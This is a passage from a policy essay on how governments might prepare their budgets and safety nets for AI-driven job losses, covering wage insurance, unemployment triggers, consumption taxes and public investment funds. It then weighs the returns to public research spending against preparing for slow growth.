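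If the economy's growth rate equaled the interest rate on government debt, the debt equation implies that a government could spend an additional 1.6 percent of GDP a year for 30 years before its debt-to-GDP ratio rose by 49 points. That is about $500 billion a year in today's economy, which would pay for generous help to people who lose their jobs if Congress had not already spent the money on something else.

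### The cost of waiting for proof

A government that waits can aim its help at the problems that appear. But it risks acting too late, as the United States did when it lost 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate took place after the damage had occurred. They cite research showing that employment in the affected places later recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there, and that few of those who had lost their jobs returned to work.

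The job-loss scenario would leave about 3 million people without work at any one time. In an interview for Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, Karen Dynan said these losses would probably be spread across occupations and regions instead of devastating particular manufacturing towns. That would spare some places a downward spiral, but politicians could overlook the problem more easily.

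Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small programmes that a government could enlarge quickly, such as help for laid-off workers and modest purchases of company shares. Alternatively, Congress could pass a law that triggers help for workers when unemployment stays above a set level, and share purchases when capital's share of income stays above its own set level. Dynan and colleagues also warn that if most gains go to the owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block later reforms.

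They did not estimate what these precautions would cost if AI had little effect. Worker programmes would probably cost little in that case, and a government can close a small programme, so it gains little by waiting. Delaying decisions until a crisis is riskier. Douglas Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending.

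### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Martha Gimbel argues for building on it in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument. The programme already exists in every state and responds to many kinds of shock. Officials do not have to decide whether AI caused a layoff, which would often be impossible to determine.

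Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that policymakers designed unemployment insurance for temporary job loss, not for major changes in the kinds of work available. A translator whose occupation is disappearing may need more than six months to enter another one. The payments also stop if the translator takes a job at half the pay.

Longer unemployment benefits could discourage people from looking for work. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) found that extensions had minimal effects when benefits already lasted a long time, as they did after the 2008 crisis. This may not hold for a first extension beyond 26 weeks, and other research finds that people search harder as their benefits run out. The risk is worth taking when jobs are scarce, because more searching then does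 little to reduce unemployment.

Better unemployment insurance will help in every recession, even if AI changes little. Many states need new computer systems first. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that old systems took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars of improper payments. According to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, bipartisan commissions have recommended basic repairs since 1980. NELP campaigns for workers, but it is right that the case for these repairs does not depend on a forecast about AI.

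Wage insurance helps people who find a new job at lower pay. Until 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, paid those aged 50 and older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The total limit was $10,000, according to The Century Foundation. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year and reached the limit after two years.

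The best evidence on wage insurance comes from Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. They compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people slightly older, who were similar except that they were eligible for wage insurance. They report in Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect on employment had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 (26 percent) more, not counting the subsidy. Higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the program's whole cost.

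A national scheme might not do as well. The study covers 76,500 workers who lost jobs because of trade, and it compares people close to age 50. Anthropic describes the Canadian and German evidence as less encouraging. Hyman and his co-authors warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. If jobs stayed scarce, an insured worker who returned to work sooner might also take a vacancy that someone else would have filled.

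Those are good reasons to start with a limited scheme open to people of all ages. If AI changed little, the scheme would still help people who lost jobs for other reasons, at a net cost between zero and the value of the subsidies.

### Retraining

Retraining has a weaker record, although some kinds work. As a share of GDP, American public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies. Dynan and colleagues cite a review that found mixed results from government training in general but large, lasting pay gains from programmes built around particular industries. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need and help people with practical problems. Screening may explain part of their success, so they might do less for workers they now turn away.

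Training is also expensive. The Century Foundation reports that training cost an average of $13,623 per person under Trade Adjustment Assistance, compared with $2,861 in the ordinary federal programme for laid-off workers. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses data from Virginia and finds that wage insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Since wage insurance could cost at most $10,000 a person, it looks like better value for people who can find another job without new skills.

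Former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon oppose most expansions of this kind, arguing in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Their objection has some merit against open-ended benefits and poorly designed courses, but much less against wage insurance, which people can receive only while working.

Short courses tied to existing vacancies will still be useful if AI changes little. A large programme to train people for jobs that officials expect AI to create could be wasted, so funding more places on courses that already get people hired is safer.

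### A universal basic income

A basic income of $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is about 16 percent of GDP, ten times the extra 1.6 percent that the government could spend each year in the scenarios above. A basic income could replace some existing benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that this would move money from poorer households to middle-income ones and to people without children or disabilities.

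Studies of smaller unconditional payments have found modest to moderate reductions in work. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) argues that these reductions would matter less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce, because people would have less work to give up.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that a basic income would help societies adapt well and would prefer to subsidise work, including meaningful work that pays badly today. Many Americans seem to agree. When a survey asked 12,000 people how to provide incomes if machines did almost all paid work, 39 percent supported guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent supported a universal payment. Public jobs would have to be worth doing, however, and Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people is the most promising kind.

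Anton Korinek's earlier suggestion of a small basic income that could grow in an emergency is also expensive. Even $1,000 a person a year would cost about $340 billion, and if AI changed little, most of it would go to people who had lost nothing. The United States could get most of the same benefit at less cost by preparing to send emergency payments instead, which would mean keeping bank details up to date and finding people who do not file tax returns. In 2020 the tax agency began sending such payments to most households within about three weeks of Congress approving them.

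### A public investment fund

A public fund that owned shares would give everyone a claim on profits if income moved from workers to owners. Dynan and colleagues think it would be harder to reverse than a tax, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling a public stake would face more obstacles. Companies also have an incentive to reduce their taxable profits, but they want to increase what they pay to shareholders.

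A fund that spent 4 percent of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion, about a ninth of the value of the American stock market, to pay every American $1,000 a year. A small fund would therefore test how the institution works without protecting many people. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 2 percent after inflation to buy shares that returned 5 percent, it would gain $3 billion a year, but it would lose $50 billion if the shares halved in value.

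Share prices already reflect high hopes for AI, so if AI merely disappointed investors, a public fund that holds shares could lose money just as tax revenue fell. *The future of tax policy* (2026), by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, is therefore too reassuring when it describes public shareholdings as insurance that earns modest returns if AI stalls. The fund would earn unusually high returns only if AI enriched companies more than investors already expect.

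A government that wants a fund should buy shares gradually across the whole market and have independent managers run it. Anthropic proposes individual investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It has an interest in policies that give voters a stake in firms like itself, but it is right that accounts need decades to grow. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years, which is useful but too little to replace a wage.

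### Where the tax revenue would come from

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes provide 36 percent of revenue and income tax provides 49 percent, with only about a fifth of income tax coming from business and investment income. If $100 of income moves from workers taxed at 25.9 percent to capital taxed at 15 percent, the government loses $10.90. At those rates, a shift equal to 5 percent of GDP would cost it about $170 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if the replaced workers were low-paid, because they already pay little tax. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* cites Yale researchers who estimate that such a shift could roughly halve the additional revenue from an AI boom by 2030.

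Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that taxes on labour could ever raise:

**highest labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour's share ÷ (1 + ε × labour's share)**

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 0.6, close to its present level, the limit is 46 percent of GDP. If labour's share fell to 0.29, the limit would be 25 percent, roughly what all levels of American government now raise from every tax. Reaching that limit would require a tax rate of 87.5 percent on wages, and rates well below that would already do serious harm.

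Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes instead. Consumption is about two-thirds of income, so raising 25 percent of GDP would require a 37.5 percent tax added to prices, whatever labour's share of income. Shareholders as well as workers pay the tax when they spend, and it does not discourage saving. At a return of 5 percent, anyone who postpones spending for 20 years can buy 2.65 times as much. A constant consumption tax reduces purchases by the same proportion now and in 20 years, so the ratio stays the same. A 40 percent tax on investment income cuts the return to 3 percent and the ratio to 1.81.

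Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax alone would take a larger share of it. The government could fix this by returning some of the money in equal payments to every household. With a 10 percent tax and a payment of $3,000, a household that spent less than $30,000 before tax would gain. It is harder to be fair to retired people, who paid income tax on the money they saved and would pay tax again when they spent it.

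The main argument for taxing capital directly is that very rich owners may reinvest most of their gains and spend little. Korinek and Lockwood accept that higher capital taxes may be necessary if AI systems one day absorb most of what they produce. In a simple model of that economy, the best tax takes about 4 percent of AI capital a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. Weinzierl wonders whether humans could still collect taxes from AI systems that were no longer under their control. He also defends capital taxes in more ordinary circumstances, arguing that people may accept an economic system more readily if its biggest winners visibly contribute.

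Capital taxes can reduce investment or drive it abroad, but taxing rents (profits above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile) does neither. However, it is hard to distinguish a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Congress could start with simpler changes, such as raising the corporate tax rate or ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited.

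Taxing computing power is less attractive. In their shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because it would discourage the investment that makes growth possible. They would tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt those that businesses use. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which would benefit from that exemption, but the same reasoning applies to any machine. In work with Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek has also made the opposing case, that a tax on technology that replaces workers could encourage firms to develop tools that help workers instead. He and Stiglitz also find that this approach stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

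A low consumption tax is the best precaution. At 2 percent it would raise up to 1.3 percent of GDP, and less if Congress exempted food or rent. If AI changed little, the money would reduce a deficit that needs reducing anyway. Introducing the tax would cause a one-time rise in prices, so Congress should wait to collect it until inflation is closer to target, but could build the collection system now.

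### One trigger in full

*Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* explains that the United States already extends unemployment benefits by 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. However, the levels are strict, and states can opt out of the easier ones. In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose that the federal government pay the full cost of these extensions. They would also abolish "look-back" rules, which compare unemployment with earlier years and so end the extensions when unemployment stays high. Those rules would be especially harmful if AI caused a lasting shortage of jobs.

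The Sahm rule is a faster alternative. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months, according to Claudia Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* finds that the rule signaled each of the nine recessions since 1960 by its fourth month. But it would miss the job-loss scenario, in which unemployment rises 1 percentage point over a decade, about 0.1 points a year.

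Policymakers can detect a slow rise in unemployment by using a fixed threshold. The table shows one possible rule and how it would have performed in the last two recessions.

| Part of the rule | Setting | 2008 recession | 2020 recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Three-month average of national unemployment, as first published | 5.6 percent in July 2008 | 7.5 percent in April 2020 |
| Threshold | 5.5 percent | Passed in July | Passed in April |
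| Delay | Help starts on the first day of the month after publication | 1 September 2008 | 1 June 2020 |
| Size | 13 more weeks of benefits, plus 13 at each of 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent; wage insurance opens to all laid-off workers | All 52 additional weeks by summer 2009 | All 52 by July 2020 |
| End | No new claims once the average falls below 5 percent | Early 2016 | Late 2021 |

If 3 million people received the additional weeks at $450 a week, and 2 million received $5,000 a year in wage insurance, the total cost would be about $80 billion a year, or 0.25 percent of GDP.

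In 2008 Congress acted before the trigger would have, passing an extension at the end of June. But it let the extra benefits lapse several times in 2010 and ended them in December 2013, when unemployment was still 6.7 percent. Under the trigger, benefits would have continued throughout. In 2020 Congress acted in March, more than two months before the trigger would have started. No rule based on monthly unemployment could have acted that quickly, so a trigger cannot replace emergency legislation.

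If the unemployment threshold for expanding support is too high, help can arrive late. Anthropic's framework reserves its main expansion of income support for unemployment of about 10 percent. After the 2008 crisis, the rate didn't reach that level until October 2009, 22 months after the recession began. If the threshold is too low, emergency help can become almost permanent. A rule that started help when the three-month average rose above 5.5 percent and ended it when the average fell below 5 percent would have kept help in place from 1974 to 1997, more than 22 years. Congress should therefore review the threshold every few years, but leave the existing one in force until it agrees on another.

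### False alarms and repeal

The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 1976 and passed its threshold again in July 2024, when it reached 0.53. Unemployment can rise because more people start looking for work, not only because firms dismiss workers. Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024) shows that growing numbers of unemployed people caused most of the rise in 2001 and 2008. An unemployment threshold of 5.5 percent would not have been reached in July 2024, when the rate was 4.3 percent.

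The Dallas Fed found that household wealth kept growing at a healthy rate during false alarms but grew slowly or fell before real recessions. Adding this test to a trigger meant for AI would be a mistake. If AI replaced workers and enriched shareholders, wealth would rise sharply while people lost their jobs, and the test would classify a real emergency as a false alarm.

Missed alarms are a greater danger than false ones, which cost little when the money goes only to people who have lost their jobs. If unemployment started at 4 percent, the job-loss scenario would raise it to only 5 percent, and the rate would leave out people who had given up looking for work. A second trigger, based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, would address both problems.

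Share purchases need a stricter test, because a mistake could leave the government with expensive assets. Labour's share of American business output is already the lowest on record, so a trigger set at the previous low would have been met without anyone knowing whether AI was the cause. Several years of low readings would be better evidence.

Congress can also repeal a trigger or stop funding it. It let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, so workers who lost their jobs after 30 June that year could not claim its wage insurance, which later research found had paid for itself. About half the states ended federal pandemic benefits early in 2021. Funding wage insurance through a small payroll contribution might protect it, since voters tend to defend benefits they feel they have earned, which is why Social Security has survived. But payroll contributions would raise too little if wages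 fell, so the law should let wage insurance draw on general tax revenue whenever the trigger is in force.

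## Should governments speed up innovation or prepare for slow growth?

Governments should do both, because policy can influence the growth rate only slightly. Public research probably returns several times its cost. However, the gains take about a decade to appear, and an affordable increase in research funding would add at most a few hundredths of a percentage point to annual growth. Even a country with excellent innovation policy would still need budgets and pensions that remain sustainable if growth stagnates.

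### What a dollar of research returns

A company that invents something keeps only part of the benefit. Competitors copy it, customers often pay less than it is worth to them, and later inventors build on it. Companies therefore tend to do less research than would be best for everyone, which is the main argument for public funding. It is hard to add up the benefits one invention at a time, and studies that try tend to focus on successful inventions.

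Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, look at the whole economy instead. They imagine a country that does no research for one year and then resumes where it left off. It saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. If productivity normally grows 1.8 percent a year, the country is about 1.8 percent poorer in every future year than it would have been. The return on research is then:

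**benefit per dollar = (growth that research produces ÷ discount rate) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP**

The discount rate is how much less a benefit is worth for each year people wait for it. Jones and Summers use 5 percent, so a permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36 percent of a year's GDP. American companies and governments together spend about 2.7 percent of GDP on research and development. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

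That figure overstates the contribution of research by attributing all growth in income per person to it. Charles Jones attributes only about half of American growth since 1950 to research. New technology may also take years to spread, and firms often have to buy new equipment to use it.

| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research produces all growth | $13.30 |
| Research produces half of growth | $6.70 |
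| Research produces a quarter of growth | $3.30 |
| Research produces all growth, after a 20-year delay | $4.90 |
| Research produces all growth, and new equipment counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Research produces half of growth, and new equipment counts as a cost | $2.00 |

With all else equal, research would still break even if it produced only 7.5 percent of growth. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as longer lives, and including them could push the return above $20.

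These are average returns on all research, but a government needs to know the return on additional research. An extra discovery today may leave only harder ones for later. With the values that fit the fall in research productivity (λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3), the gain from extra research fades by 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 percent a year. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5 to 10.4 percent, which cuts the return from $13.30 to $6.40. Jones and Summers try other values and get returns between $3.70 and $11.40.

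The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the method is also limited because it combines public and private research, so it can't show whether government funding is more or less effective than average.

### Evidence from American research budgets

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examine public research on its own. Comparing research budgets with later growth would be misleading if Congress changed the budgets in response to the economy. They therefore read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made 257 large changes to the research funding of five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 that were responses to short-term economic conditions, such as the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had unrelated aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths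 from cancer. They then compared productivity over the 15 years after a change with what earlier data would have predicted.

After an unexpected increase in non-defence research funding, total factor productivity hardly changed for several years. It then rose slowly, and the gains became statistically significant after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent, which means that each additional dollar of accumulated research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to GDP every year. The government has to spend about 16 cents per dollar each year to replace knowledge that goes out of date. CBO puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4 percent, and a study based on tax incentives puts the return on private research at 55 percent. Public research may have a higher return because about a third of non-defence funding goes to basic science, compared with 6 percent of private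 research spending.

The finding that returns are high is more certain than the exact figure. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return at 150 to 300 percent. Much of the evidence comes from the space race. Baily and colleagues describe how the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off a burst of American spending on science. Without the space-race years, the result is only marginally significant. NASA received most of the extra money in the historical data but now accounts for only about 13 percent of non-defence research spending. The results for defence research are inconclusive.

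The study also suggests that Congress contributed to the productivity slowdown but didn't cause most of it. American TFP growth was about 1 percentage point lower in 1970–1989 than in 1947–1969, and slower growth in public research explains roughly a quarter of that drop.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also argue that non-defence research pays for itself in the long run, because the government needs to collect only 9 cents in tax from each extra dollar of GDP to cover the cost. Economists at CBO are less optimistic. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) estimate that an extra $30 billion a year for ten years, an increase of about a third, would make potential output 0.1 to 0.3 percent higher in 2056. If the government borrowed the money, each dollar would add about $3.60 to GDP over 30 years, after discounting later gains.

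The deficit would nevertheless rise by $2.32 for each dollar spent. Higher tax revenue and other effects of growth would recover about 35 cents, but interest would cost $1.67, partly because faster growth raises interest rates on debt the government already has. If Congress cut other spending instead of borrowing, the deficit would rise by only 11 cents. A year earlier, CBO's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects…* (2025) had projected a GDP gain of 0.8 percent by 2055 and smaller 30-year deficits even with borrowing. Research is worth funding because it makes people richer, but a finance ministry shouldn't count on it to reduce the debt when the estimated effect on deficits changed sign within a year.

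Supporters of research sometimes promise results too soon. In *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025), the pro-innovation think tank ITIF estimates that such a cut would save $620 billion over ten years but shrink the economy by nearly $1 trillion, or about $1.60 for each dollar saved. Campbell and colleagues find a loss of only about 50 cents per dollar in the first decade, which fits the long delay in the historical data much better. Most of the damage from a cut will come after the government that made it has left office, although the savings begin at once.

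### Comparing the policies

A government can also encourage innovation without paying for research directly. In a 2019 review of innovation policies, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Heidi Williams rated the evidence for tax credits and skilled immigration highest, and the evidence for research grants as medium. The work on American research budgets, which came later, strengthens the case for grants.

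**Tax credits** increase research. When Britain extended generous tax relief to more medium-sized companies in 2008, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that newly eligible companies roughly doubled their research spending and obtained about 60 percent more patents. But companies can relabel ordinary costs as research. The British tax authority estimated that about a quarter of the money in the small-company scheme went to mistaken or fraudulent claims in 2020–21.

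**Skilled immigration** costs the government very little. Petra Moser and colleagues found that American patenting rose 31 percent in the chemistry fields where Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany worked. Evidence from American visa lotteries is less consistent. One study found that companies that won extra visas did not patent more, while another found that start-ups that won them did.

**Faster permits** are worth pursuing because delay is expensive, but nobody knows how much they would raise growth, and there is little evidence of a large effect on national productivity. American environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2019 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated that limits on housing in productive cities had cut American growth by more than a third since the 1960s. The economist Brian Greaney later found errors in the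 calculation, and correcting them made the effect far smaller.

Competition can encourage companies to innovate or leave them with too little money to do so. Studies found that European companies exposed to Chinese imports patented more, while exposed American companies patented less. The 1956 settlement that forced the Bell telephone company to license its patents for free is a clearer case. Other inventors built on those patents in many industries, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out rivals.

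**Help with adopting AI** has the least direct evidence. Management advice can work well. In an experiment with Indian textile companies, free consulting raised productivity 17 percent within a year. Software subsidies have a worse record. Britain closed a software discount scheme for small companies early, after it had reached a tiny fraction of the 100,000 it was meant for.

The value of each policy also depends on what is holding growth back. When ideas are scarce, a country needs more researchers. If AI supplies many ideas, the country instead needs more laboratories, electricity, clinical trials, and companies able to use what AI has found. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on that reasoning.

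| Policy | Strength of evidence | Value if ideas are scarce | Value if AI supplies many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research grants | Fairly strong | High | High for experiments, lower for desk research |
| Tax credits | Strong for research spending | Medium | Lower |
| Skilled immigration | Strong overall | High | Medium |
| Faster permits | Weak for national productivity | Medium | High |
| Competition | Mixed | Medium | High |
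| Help with adopting AI | Weak | Low to medium | High |

Grants for laboratories, trials and shared data are the best use of public money in either future, because ideas need testing whether a person or a machine proposes them. Faster permits are also a safe choice despite the weak evidence, since homes and power lines are useful even without an AI boom. Tax credits are a worse choice if AI makes research cheap, because they would subsidise work that companies could easily afford.

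### The case for living with slow growth

Even if research has high returns, faster growth may not be the right main goal for a government. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder that built on Jones and Summers's method, concluded that work on science policy and skilled immigration was probably worth funding, but it remained sceptical that speeding up innovation should be society's first priority.

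Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that much of the slowdown in American growth resulted from success. Growth in GDP per person fell from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1 percent between 2000 and 2016. He attributes about 0.8 points of the 1.25-point fall to slower growth in the number of workers per person and in their skills. Women gained better-paid work and control over when to have children, families became smaller, the population aged, and gains in schooling slowed. He attributes another 0.2 points to the shift to services, which he also counts as a success because it resulted from goods becoming cheaper.

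On this view, a government that tried to restore the old growth rate would be working against choices that people were right to make. The argument works well for GDP per person but explains less of the slowdown in output per hour. Growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 percentage points around 2005, much too suddenly for a change in family size to be the cause. Even if past success caused the slowdown, a research grant that returns several times its cost is still worth funding.

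Post-growth economists want societies to stop depending on growth. Tim Jackson, of the University of Surrey, argued in *Prosperity without Growth* (2009) that rich countries cannot cut their environmental damage fast enough while their output keeps growing. He also describes a "productivity trap". If output per hour rises 1 percent a year and total output stays the same, the economy needs 26 percent fewer hours of work after 30 years. Either many people lose their jobs, or the working week shrinks, for example from 35 hours to 26. Jackson favours shorter hours and more jobs in care, crafts and culture, where much of the work's value comes from the time people spend on it.

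The welfare proposals in this literature include free basic services, more spending on preventing illness, and taxes on wealth. Several would be useful whether or not the economy grows. Preventing illness, for example, reduces the need for treatment in either case. But researchers have done little to test the programme as a whole. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth, the branch of this literature that wants rich economies to shrink, and classed almost 90 percent as opinion rather than analysis.

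### Ageing, debt and poorer countries

Ageing is the hardest problem for a welfare system without growth. Suppose 100 workers each earn 100 and support 30 retired people, who each receive 50. The workers pay 15 each and keep 85. If the number of retired people rises to 40 and nobody's output grows, each worker pays 20 and keeps 80. If pay and pensions also grow 1 percent a year for 20 years, each worker keeps about 98 and each pension rises to 61. Workers hand over the same share of their pay in both cases, but growth leaves everyone better off, whereas without it retired people and workers compete for a fixed amount. Jackson and two colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 review that post-growth economists had not yet worked out how to fund welfare systems as the relative cost of care rises.

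Japan's total output grew slowly because its working-age population was shrinking, but its workers kept becoming more productive. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculated that Japanese GDP per working-age adult rose 32 percent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than in the United States. Japan's experience therefore doesn't prove that an ageing country can manage without growth.

Jackson and Peter Victor have built a model in which an economy with interest-bearing debt stays stable without growing, but the transition would be painful for a government that already owes a lot. With American debt at 101 percent of GDP, a real interest rate of 1.8 percent and no growth, the government would need a primary surplus of 1.8 percent of GDP to keep the debt ratio steady. Moving there from a primary deficit of 2 percent would take tax rises or spending cuts worth 3.8 percent of GDP, or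 about $1.2 trillion a year. If the real interest rate also fell to zero, the adjustment would be 2 percent of GDP.

Most post-growth economists accept that poorer countries need to grow and would limit only rich ones. But poorer countries use ideas that rich countries pay for. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) find in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that American non-defence research raises growth abroad, mainly outside the OECD. By their rough calculation, the worldwide return is about twice the domestic one. A rich country that stopped funding research because it no longer wanted growth would therefore hold back people who need growth much more. Jackson's supporters could correctly reply that a country can pay for vaccines and solar panels without raising its own consumption, which is a good reason to protect research even in a post-growth budget.

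### Paying for both

Most measures on the two lists do not compete for money. Skilled immigration, faster permits and stronger competition cost the government little, and so do pension rules that adjust to growth. An extra $30 billion a year for research would be about 0.1 percent of American GDP, less than a tenth of what a 2 percent consumption tax could raise.

Speeding up innovation and preparing for slow growth conflict when a government tries to reduce its deficit. Research is easy to cut because its benefits arrive many years later and few voters would notice. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, show that recent American deficit cuts fell mostly on defence research and largely spared non-defence research. They warn that future cuts to non-defence research could do more harm to growth, so a government that made them to prepare for slow growth would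 make it more likely. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 included cuts of up to half at some research agencies, according to ITIF.

Borrowing for research avoids that conflict but adds to the debt, so it is safer to fund research through taxes or cuts to non-investment spending. Funding should also rise gradually. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of an increase in research spending goes to higher pay for existing scientists, because training new ones takes years. Admitting more scientists from abroad at the same time would let the same budget buy more research.

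Helping people who are struggling now has a stronger claim on money than research that may pay off in 2040, and governments can't settle that choice by estimating average returns. But cutting research would pay for very little of that help. If Congress ended all funding for non-defence research, it would save about $90 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what Auerbach and Gale think it would take to bring the debt ratio back to about its present level by 2056.
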